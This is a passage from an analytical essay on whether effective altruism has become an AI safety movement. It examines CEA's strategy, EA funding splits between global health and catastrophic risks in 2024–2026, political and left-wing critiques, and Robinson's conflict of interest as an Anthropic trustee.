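AI was more prominent in this talk than in the strategy. Robinson cited polling in which about a quarter of British people saw at least a 10% chance of AI causing human extinction within a century. He credited EA with helping to turn AI safety from a niche concern into a thriving field. He also said he felt angry at corporations that "recklessly race" to develop technologies that could endanger everyone, though he did not name any. But he discussed AI alongside cuts to foreign aid and the treatment of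 farmed shrimp, and did not argue for changing the balance between causes.

Robinson and Howie did not reopen the question in their progress report either, describing the principles-first approach as settled and hardly mentioning AI. The number of people involved with CEA grew by 20–25% at every level of engagement in 2025, well above targets of 7.5–10%, with almost no increase in spending on comparable activities. They aimed for slower growth of 10–15% in 2026 to prepare for much faster growth from 2027. Their work on EA's public image still lagged, and MacAskill had called the whole effort to manage that image a failure.

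Preparing for 2027 is sensible if transformative AI is a decade or more away. Someone who expects it within three years would probably want CEA to use the people it already has. Robinson may have good reasons for his timetable, but he did not give them in the talk or the progress report. He also did not return to the doubts he had expressed in 2024 about the right balance.

CEA's grantmaking is the best evidence that it is shifting towards transformative AI. If the new Transformative AI Fund is the Long-Term Future Fund renamed, CEA has narrowed a fund for long-term problems in general to one for AI.

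### Can EA recruit people and keep an open mind?

In May 2026 a former CEA employee who posts as hbesceli argued that growth itself was damaging EA. In *My disagreements with CEA's approach to stewarding EA* (2026), hbesceli supported putting principles first but thought CEA was not really doing so. In hbesceli's view, CEA should first ask whether people in EA actually follow its principles, but community builders were instead leading newcomers towards answers the builders had already chosen.

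The best evidence came from hbesceli's job running CEA's grants for local groups between 2018 and 2021. CEA had judged those groups largely by examples of members who went on to potentially important jobs. Organisers often gave members careers advice, so they had a financial reason to recommend work that CEA would recognise as valuable. A student who carefully chose some other career might count for less than one who took an approved job without much thought. hbesceli did not know whether funders still judged groups this way. An organiser from Lund, Sweden, said their group had never cared only about career changes.

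This problem could push EA towards AI without anyone choosing that direction. If the people who judge careers think AI safety matters most, groups that want funding have a reason to send members into it. Richard Ngo, a commenter, feared that EA would end up mainly recruiting for Anthropic, and saw this as another reason not to judge student groups by the jobs their members get. In hbesceli's view, people who want growth to fill AI safety jobs should recruit for AI safety openly.

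McCurdy replied in June. She agreed that EA should remain a question, but thought that the question helps no one unless people act on it, which is why CEA measures career changes and other actions. She accepted that people can chase any measure at the expense of its purpose, and asked for evidence of where CEA was harming the community. A year earlier, she had acknowledged that CEA might put too much weight on growth simply because it already had programmes for it. Robinson does not appear to have joined the discussion.

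Arden Koehler, a long-standing member, thought AI explained some of the change. People who believe they have little time left feel less free to debate and more pressed to act, even when they are very uncertain. Koehler found this sad but reasonable, since EA has always been about doing good as well as thinking about it. The risk is that people who expect AI to arrive soon also have less time to discover they were wrong.

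Tristan Katz saw no problem in guiding newcomers towards AI safety, since a science teacher can explain climate change and encourage students to work on it while still teaching them to question things. Another commenter, Euan McLean, asked whether EA should be as confident in its answers as a teacher is about how a cell works. Katz conceded that economics or conservation biology might be a better comparison. Arepo thought even this was too generous to the usual arguments about AI catastrophe, since many economists reject them. A teacher in such an unsettled field would normally also present the main objections, and would not expect their pay to depend on how many students agreed.

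## Is effective altruism really an AI safety movement, as its critics say?

In mid-September 2026, the US Department of War posted the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism" on X. Several prominent people in AI had called for slower development, and President Trump had replied that the danger was a hoax. Scribner (2026) reports in *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman* that Emil Michael, an under secretary at the department, blamed the push for AI safety on an ideology he called "pretty dystopian". *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026) recounts that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth accused effective altruists of using "sanctimonious rhetoric" against the military. Gold (2026) reported in *Behind the Trump administration’s pro-AI meme campaign* that the administration, which was running a campaign of pro-AI memes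 at the time, was casting effective altruists as the enemy.

A memo attacking EA then began to circulate in the White House. Curi and Caputo (2026), in *Trump allies open new front on Anthropic CEO*, report that it was written by a political adviser to Trump who works outside the White House. The adviser claimed that EA had "built the AI-doom pipeline" and put foreigners before citizens and "shrimp over families". The adviser also named Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and its president, his sister Daniela, among the people who built the movement's network. Both deny being effective altruists.

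Robinson told the news agency AFP that "it would be false to say EA is AI safety", though he agreed that AI safety currently gets the most emphasis of any cause (eNCA, *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story*, 9 November 2026). He added that global health and development had received "much more money than AI" for many years. He thought EA's ideas were just strange enough for people to misread them, and he welcomed the attention as a chance to explain them better.

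Robinson had been saying most of this since 2024. The claim about money was a more specific defence, and it can be checked.

### Does global health get more money?

The most complete estimate comes from Giving What We Can, a charity that asks people to pledge a tenth of their income. *Updates on the effective giving ecosystem 2026* (Moore, 2026) covers more than 70 organisations that raise or grant money according to EA principles. Together they moved about $2 billion in 2025, up from $1.2 billion in 2024. About half went to global health and about 30% to reducing global catastrophic risks, which include pandemics as well as AI. Moore counted only money for projects that an impact-focused evaluator had recommended or funded.

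Multiplying Moore's rounded totals by the rounded shares gives these rough amounts for 2025:

| | Total | Global health | Catastrophic risks | Animal welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $1 billion | $350 million | $500 million | $100 million |
| GiveWell | $490 million | $490 million | none | none |
| Everyone else | $490 million | $200 million | $100 million | $50 million |
| All | $2 billion | $1 billion | $600 million | $150–200 million |

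Robinson was therefore right about 2025. Global health received around $400 million more than all catastrophic risks combined, and only part of the money for those risks went to AI. The real gap may be smaller, because Moore had no figures from a few funders, including one that specialises in AI safety.

Robinson's claim about "many years" is harder to check, but the 2024 figures support him too. That year, organisations other than Coefficient moved about $325 million to global health, while all the organisations together, including Coefficient, moved about $240 million to catastrophic risks. Funding for catastrophic risks had grown to $600 million by 2025, so global health's lead is less secure than Robinson made it sound.

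His claim also depends on counting GiveWell as part of EA. Without GiveWell, the 2025 total for global health falls to about $550 million, slightly less than the total for catastrophic risks. Singer counts people who give through evaluators such as GiveWell as members of the movement, but some of them may just want a good charity and have no interest in EA. A commenter on Moore's memo suspected that cuts to foreign aid had prompted some of GiveWell's new donations. Critics define EA differently. Compact's *Misanthropic Altruism*, a hostile essay, counts six EA-aligned grantmakers that gave away $1.25 billion in 2025.

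A reader who looks only at Coefficient Giving, the movement's largest funder, will reach the opposite conclusion to Robinson's. Jacobin reported that nearly $490 million of Coefficient's roughly $840 million in 2025 grants went to long-term and existential risk, overwhelmingly AI safety, while global health and development got about $150 million. Jacobin's figure for catastrophic risks agrees with Moore's, but its figure for health is some $200 million lower. Jacobin used the *EA Grants Database*, which collects only what funders publish, and may also have defined global health more narrowly. Coefficient's *Cool Things Our Global Health & Wellbeing Grantees Accomplished in 2025* (2026) put its 2025 grants for people and farm animals at over $400 million, which fits Moore's estimate fairly well.

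People have drawn mistaken conclusions from published grants before. *Historical EA funding data* at first reported that EA grantmaking had fallen steadily since 2022 and that AI was squeezing out global health. Readers then pointed out missing grants, including perhaps half of Coefficient's spending on catastrophic risks in 2025, and the post withdrew some of its conclusions. One commenter thought most money for EA causes might come from funders that nobody counts as part of EA.

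Global health funding will probably stay ahead of AI safety funding in 2026. GiveWell's *Scaling Our Impact, with Support from a $1 Billion Commitment* (2026) reports that it committed $418 million in grants in 2025 and had passed $400 million for 2026 by July. GiveWell expected to approach or exceed $1 billion for the year, partly because Coefficient Giving had raised its commitment to GiveWell to $1 billion. Coefficient more than tripled its spending on technical AI safety in 2025, from $46 million to $157 million. But its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) says its AI giving might not grow dramatically in 2026, because staff might spend their time setting up organisations that could use more money later.

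### People, talks and opinions

Robinson chose funding, the measure that best suits his case. Global health leads on funding mainly because of GiveWell, which CEA does not run. On CEA's own main stages in 2023, existential risk got about three times as much space as global health.

Spending figures also understate how many people in EA work on AI. Much of GiveWell's funding pays for things like bed nets and medicines, which health workers in poor countries deliver. Its research team had 79 people in July 2026, which works out to more than $5 million of the previous year's grants per person. In AI safety, the money mostly pays for researchers and their training. ML Alignment & Theory Scholars (MATS), a programme Coefficient Giving has funded since 2019, started with five fellows and now trains several groups of around 100 fellows each year. It reports that over 80% of its alumni work full-time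 on AI safety and security. Not all of them come from EA, but a movement could easily spend most of its money on malaria while most of its ambitious young members look for jobs in AI.

There are few recent figures on how many people in EA work on each cause. In *The soul of EA is in trouble*, a member of the movement describes a "tidal wave" of people who used to call themselves effective altruists and now just say they work on AI safety. This is one person's impression, though 80,000 Hours' decision to concentrate on AI is consistent with it. If that impression is accurate, surveys of EA will miss part of the shift, because people who no longer use the label are less likely to fill them in. The 2024 survey, in which AI risk and global poverty were almost tied as members' top cause, may therefore make the movement look more evenly split than it would if those people were included.

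Some people have moved from older causes to AI without leaving EA. Coefficient's chief executive spent most of their time there on global health, and at first doubted that the AI work was as important as colleagues thought. Nadav Brandes, a genetics researcher who spoke to AFP at EA Global in New York, had found the focus on AI "a little bit off-putting" before deciding that this reaction was a mistake. Their stories resemble Robinson's. Critics might call this a pipeline, but the same shift would be likely if people in EA took AI seriously and kept talking to each other.

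### What will Anthropic's staff do with their money?

A few rich donors could soon make Robinson's claim false. Anthropic went public in November 2026 at a value of around $1.5 trillion, according to Jacobin, and many of its early employees had ties to EA. The $400 million funding gap between global health and catastrophic risks in 2025 is about 0.03% of that value.

Nobody knows where the new money will go. Moore called these donors a possible "third wave" and thought they could bring the largest increase in funding EA had seen, but was unsure when the money would arrive or how much of it donors would give according to EA's principles. As a student, Dario Amodei pledged 10% of his income, and other newly wealthy people have given to GiveWell for years. Some are working with Coefficient to spread their donations across animal welfare, biosecurity and AI. Someone who works on AI safety all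 day might want to fund more of it, or might feel that the money is needed more for fighting malaria.

If the donors chose to fund malaria prevention, the split between causes would look healthier, but EA would still depend more on the AI industry, because an AI company's profits would pay for the bed nets.

### A front for AI regulation?

David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advises Trump, had made the administration's main accusation a year earlier. As Roytburg reports in *You don’t hate AI because of genuine dislike* (2025), Sacks claimed that a "Doomer Industrial Complex", funded by EA billionaires, had spent $1 billion turning Americans against AI. He relied on Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher who had traced that sum to a few donors, chiefly Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz through Open Philanthropy. Sacks also cited polling in which 83% of respondents in China thought AI's benefits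 outweighed its harms, compared with 39% in the United States.

Robinson's answer rebuts the critics if they mean that EA exists to promote AI regulation. Weiss-Blatt traced $1 billion to work on AI risk, and EA organisations moved about that much to global health in 2025 alone. The White House memo also undermines the idea, because a front for AI regulation would have little reason to help foreigners or shrimp.

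The narrower charge, that EA built much of the field that now calls for regulation, is mostly true. Coefficient takes credit for having "jumpstarted" work on AI safety in 2015, and Brandes told AFP that without these pioneers nobody would take the issue very seriously even now. Robinson has praised EA for helping the field grow. EA's spending on malaria is irrelevant to this charge, because a movement can spend most of its money on health and still be the main early funder of AI safety.

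Sacks goes well beyond the evidence when he concludes that donors manufactured the public's fears. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about EA, told Roytburg that most people worry about cheating, bias and losing their jobs, not the harms the billionaires talk about. Adelstein also objected that a risk is no less real because rich people worry about it. Weiss-Blatt's map includes hundreds of separate university labs, charities and blogs, and their similar language does not prove that they coordinate. By September 2026 the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind had also called for slower development, and Forlini cites a poll in which 63% of Americans saw at least a moderate risk of AI destroying humanity.

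### Money for its own members

Jacob Davis attacked EA from the left in Jacobin. He does not object to bed nets, but he argues that EA's original idea now matters less than building "a playground and safety net" for a small, privileged group around the tech industry. In his view, AI safety funding mainly supports a growing number of conferences, think tanks and fellowships for people already in that group.

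Davis also thinks AI safety fails two of EA's own tests: whether extra effort would help and whether others neglect the problem. He points out that nobody has a reliable technical plan for making AI safe, and that money is pouring into Anthropic. He adds that much safety research, such as training models on human feedback, has made AI more capable without making it safe.

The argument about neglect is weak because investment in Anthropic is not funding for safety. Investors buy its shares to make money from AI, and Davis himself says that most effective altruists see building more capable AI as opposed to safety. The lack of a full plan also does not show that safety research is useless, since medical charities fund cancer research without a plan to cure every cancer. The objection that safety research speeds up AI is more serious, and many people in EA have raised it themselves.

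Robinson's figures show that Jacobin's headline, *Effective Altruism Is Increasingly Just Funding Itself*, is wrong about the movement as a whole, because most of the global health money goes to people who have never heard of EA. The figures don't rebut the complaint about AI grants. Every research field pays its own researchers, but in a small field grantmakers and grantees often know each other well. Coefficient's chief executive disclosed in the annual letter that his wife had started working at MATS, which Coefficient funds. Robinson's own past at Coefficient raises the same concern about CEA's funding. Disclosure helps, but outsiders still can't tell from it whether a stranger with a better project would have got the money.

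### Too close to the companies

Connor Williams criticises EA for nearly the opposite reason to Sacks. In *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It*, published in the online magazine *AI Frontiers*, Williams (2026) argues that the movement has grown too close to AI companies and too willing to hand the future to AI. Williams wants humanists to lead the opposition instead.

Effective altruism does have ties to AI companies. Open Philanthropy reportedly gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017. Holden Karnofsky, who used to lead Open Philanthropy, now works at Anthropic and is married to Daniela Amodei. Coefficient competes with AI companies for staff, and some of its candidates think they could do as much good on a company's safety team while earning millions of dollars a year. People with friends, job prospects or shares at Anthropic may find it hard to conclude that governments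 should stop it. But some people in EA, including Holly Elmore of PauseAI, campaign against the companies.

Robinson's answer to AFP does not address this criticism. Spending more on malaria than on AI does not show whether EA's leaders would oppose an AI company, and Robinson himself was part of Anthropic's governance for over two years.

Robinson served on Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which is meant to hold the company to its stated mission of developing AI for humanity's long-term benefit. Morley, Berger and Simmerman (2023), who helped design the trust as Anthropic's outside lawyers, explain how it works in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*. The trustees hold special shares that are worth very little but let them elect directors, at first one out of five and eventually three, a majority. They also get advance notice of some major decisions and can ask the company for information.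 Anthropic chose the first trustees, who serve one-year terms, and the trustees choose their successors after consulting the company. But a large enough majority of shareholders can change the rules without the trustees' consent.

Robinson joined the trust when it began in 2023, before he took over CEA. Anthropic (2026) announced on 21 January 2026 that his term had ended. During his term, the trustees appointed directors including Reed Hastings, the co-founder of Netflix. Trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic, so Robinson did not stand to gain from its share price.

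His two jobs conflicted. As a trustee, he was supposed to help Anthropic pursue both profit and its mission. As head of CEA, he ran the conferences and courses where people decide whether to work for Anthropic or campaign against it. He could reasonably reply that a seat with power over the board is a better way to influence a company than protesting outside, and that someone who cares about AI risk should take it. But a member who wanted CEA to criticise Anthropic would have had to ask an Anthropic trustee.

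Another trustee, Jason Matheny, who runs the research organisation RAND, stepped down in December 2023 to avoid conflicts with RAND's policy work, according to Longterm Wiki's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*. Robinson became head of CEA two months later and stayed on the trust for almost two more years. His conflict was less direct because CEA does much less policy work than RAND, but he was still a trustee when he criticised reckless companies, without naming any, at EA Global in 2025.

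When he left, Robinson said he admired Anthropic's leaders and trustees for their commitment to safety and was impressed by how well it had lasted as the company grew. He was grateful that Anthropic remained "in the hands of leaders who care deeply about its mission". Williams could fairly cite this praise as an example of the closeness that worries him, though people often say kind things when they leave a board. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former judge whose appointment to the trust Anthropic announced that day, has since resigned from it to become Anthropic's chief global affairs officer. Robinson has had no formal role at the company since January, so he is freer to criticise it, but none of the remarks AFP quoted in November were about Anthropic.
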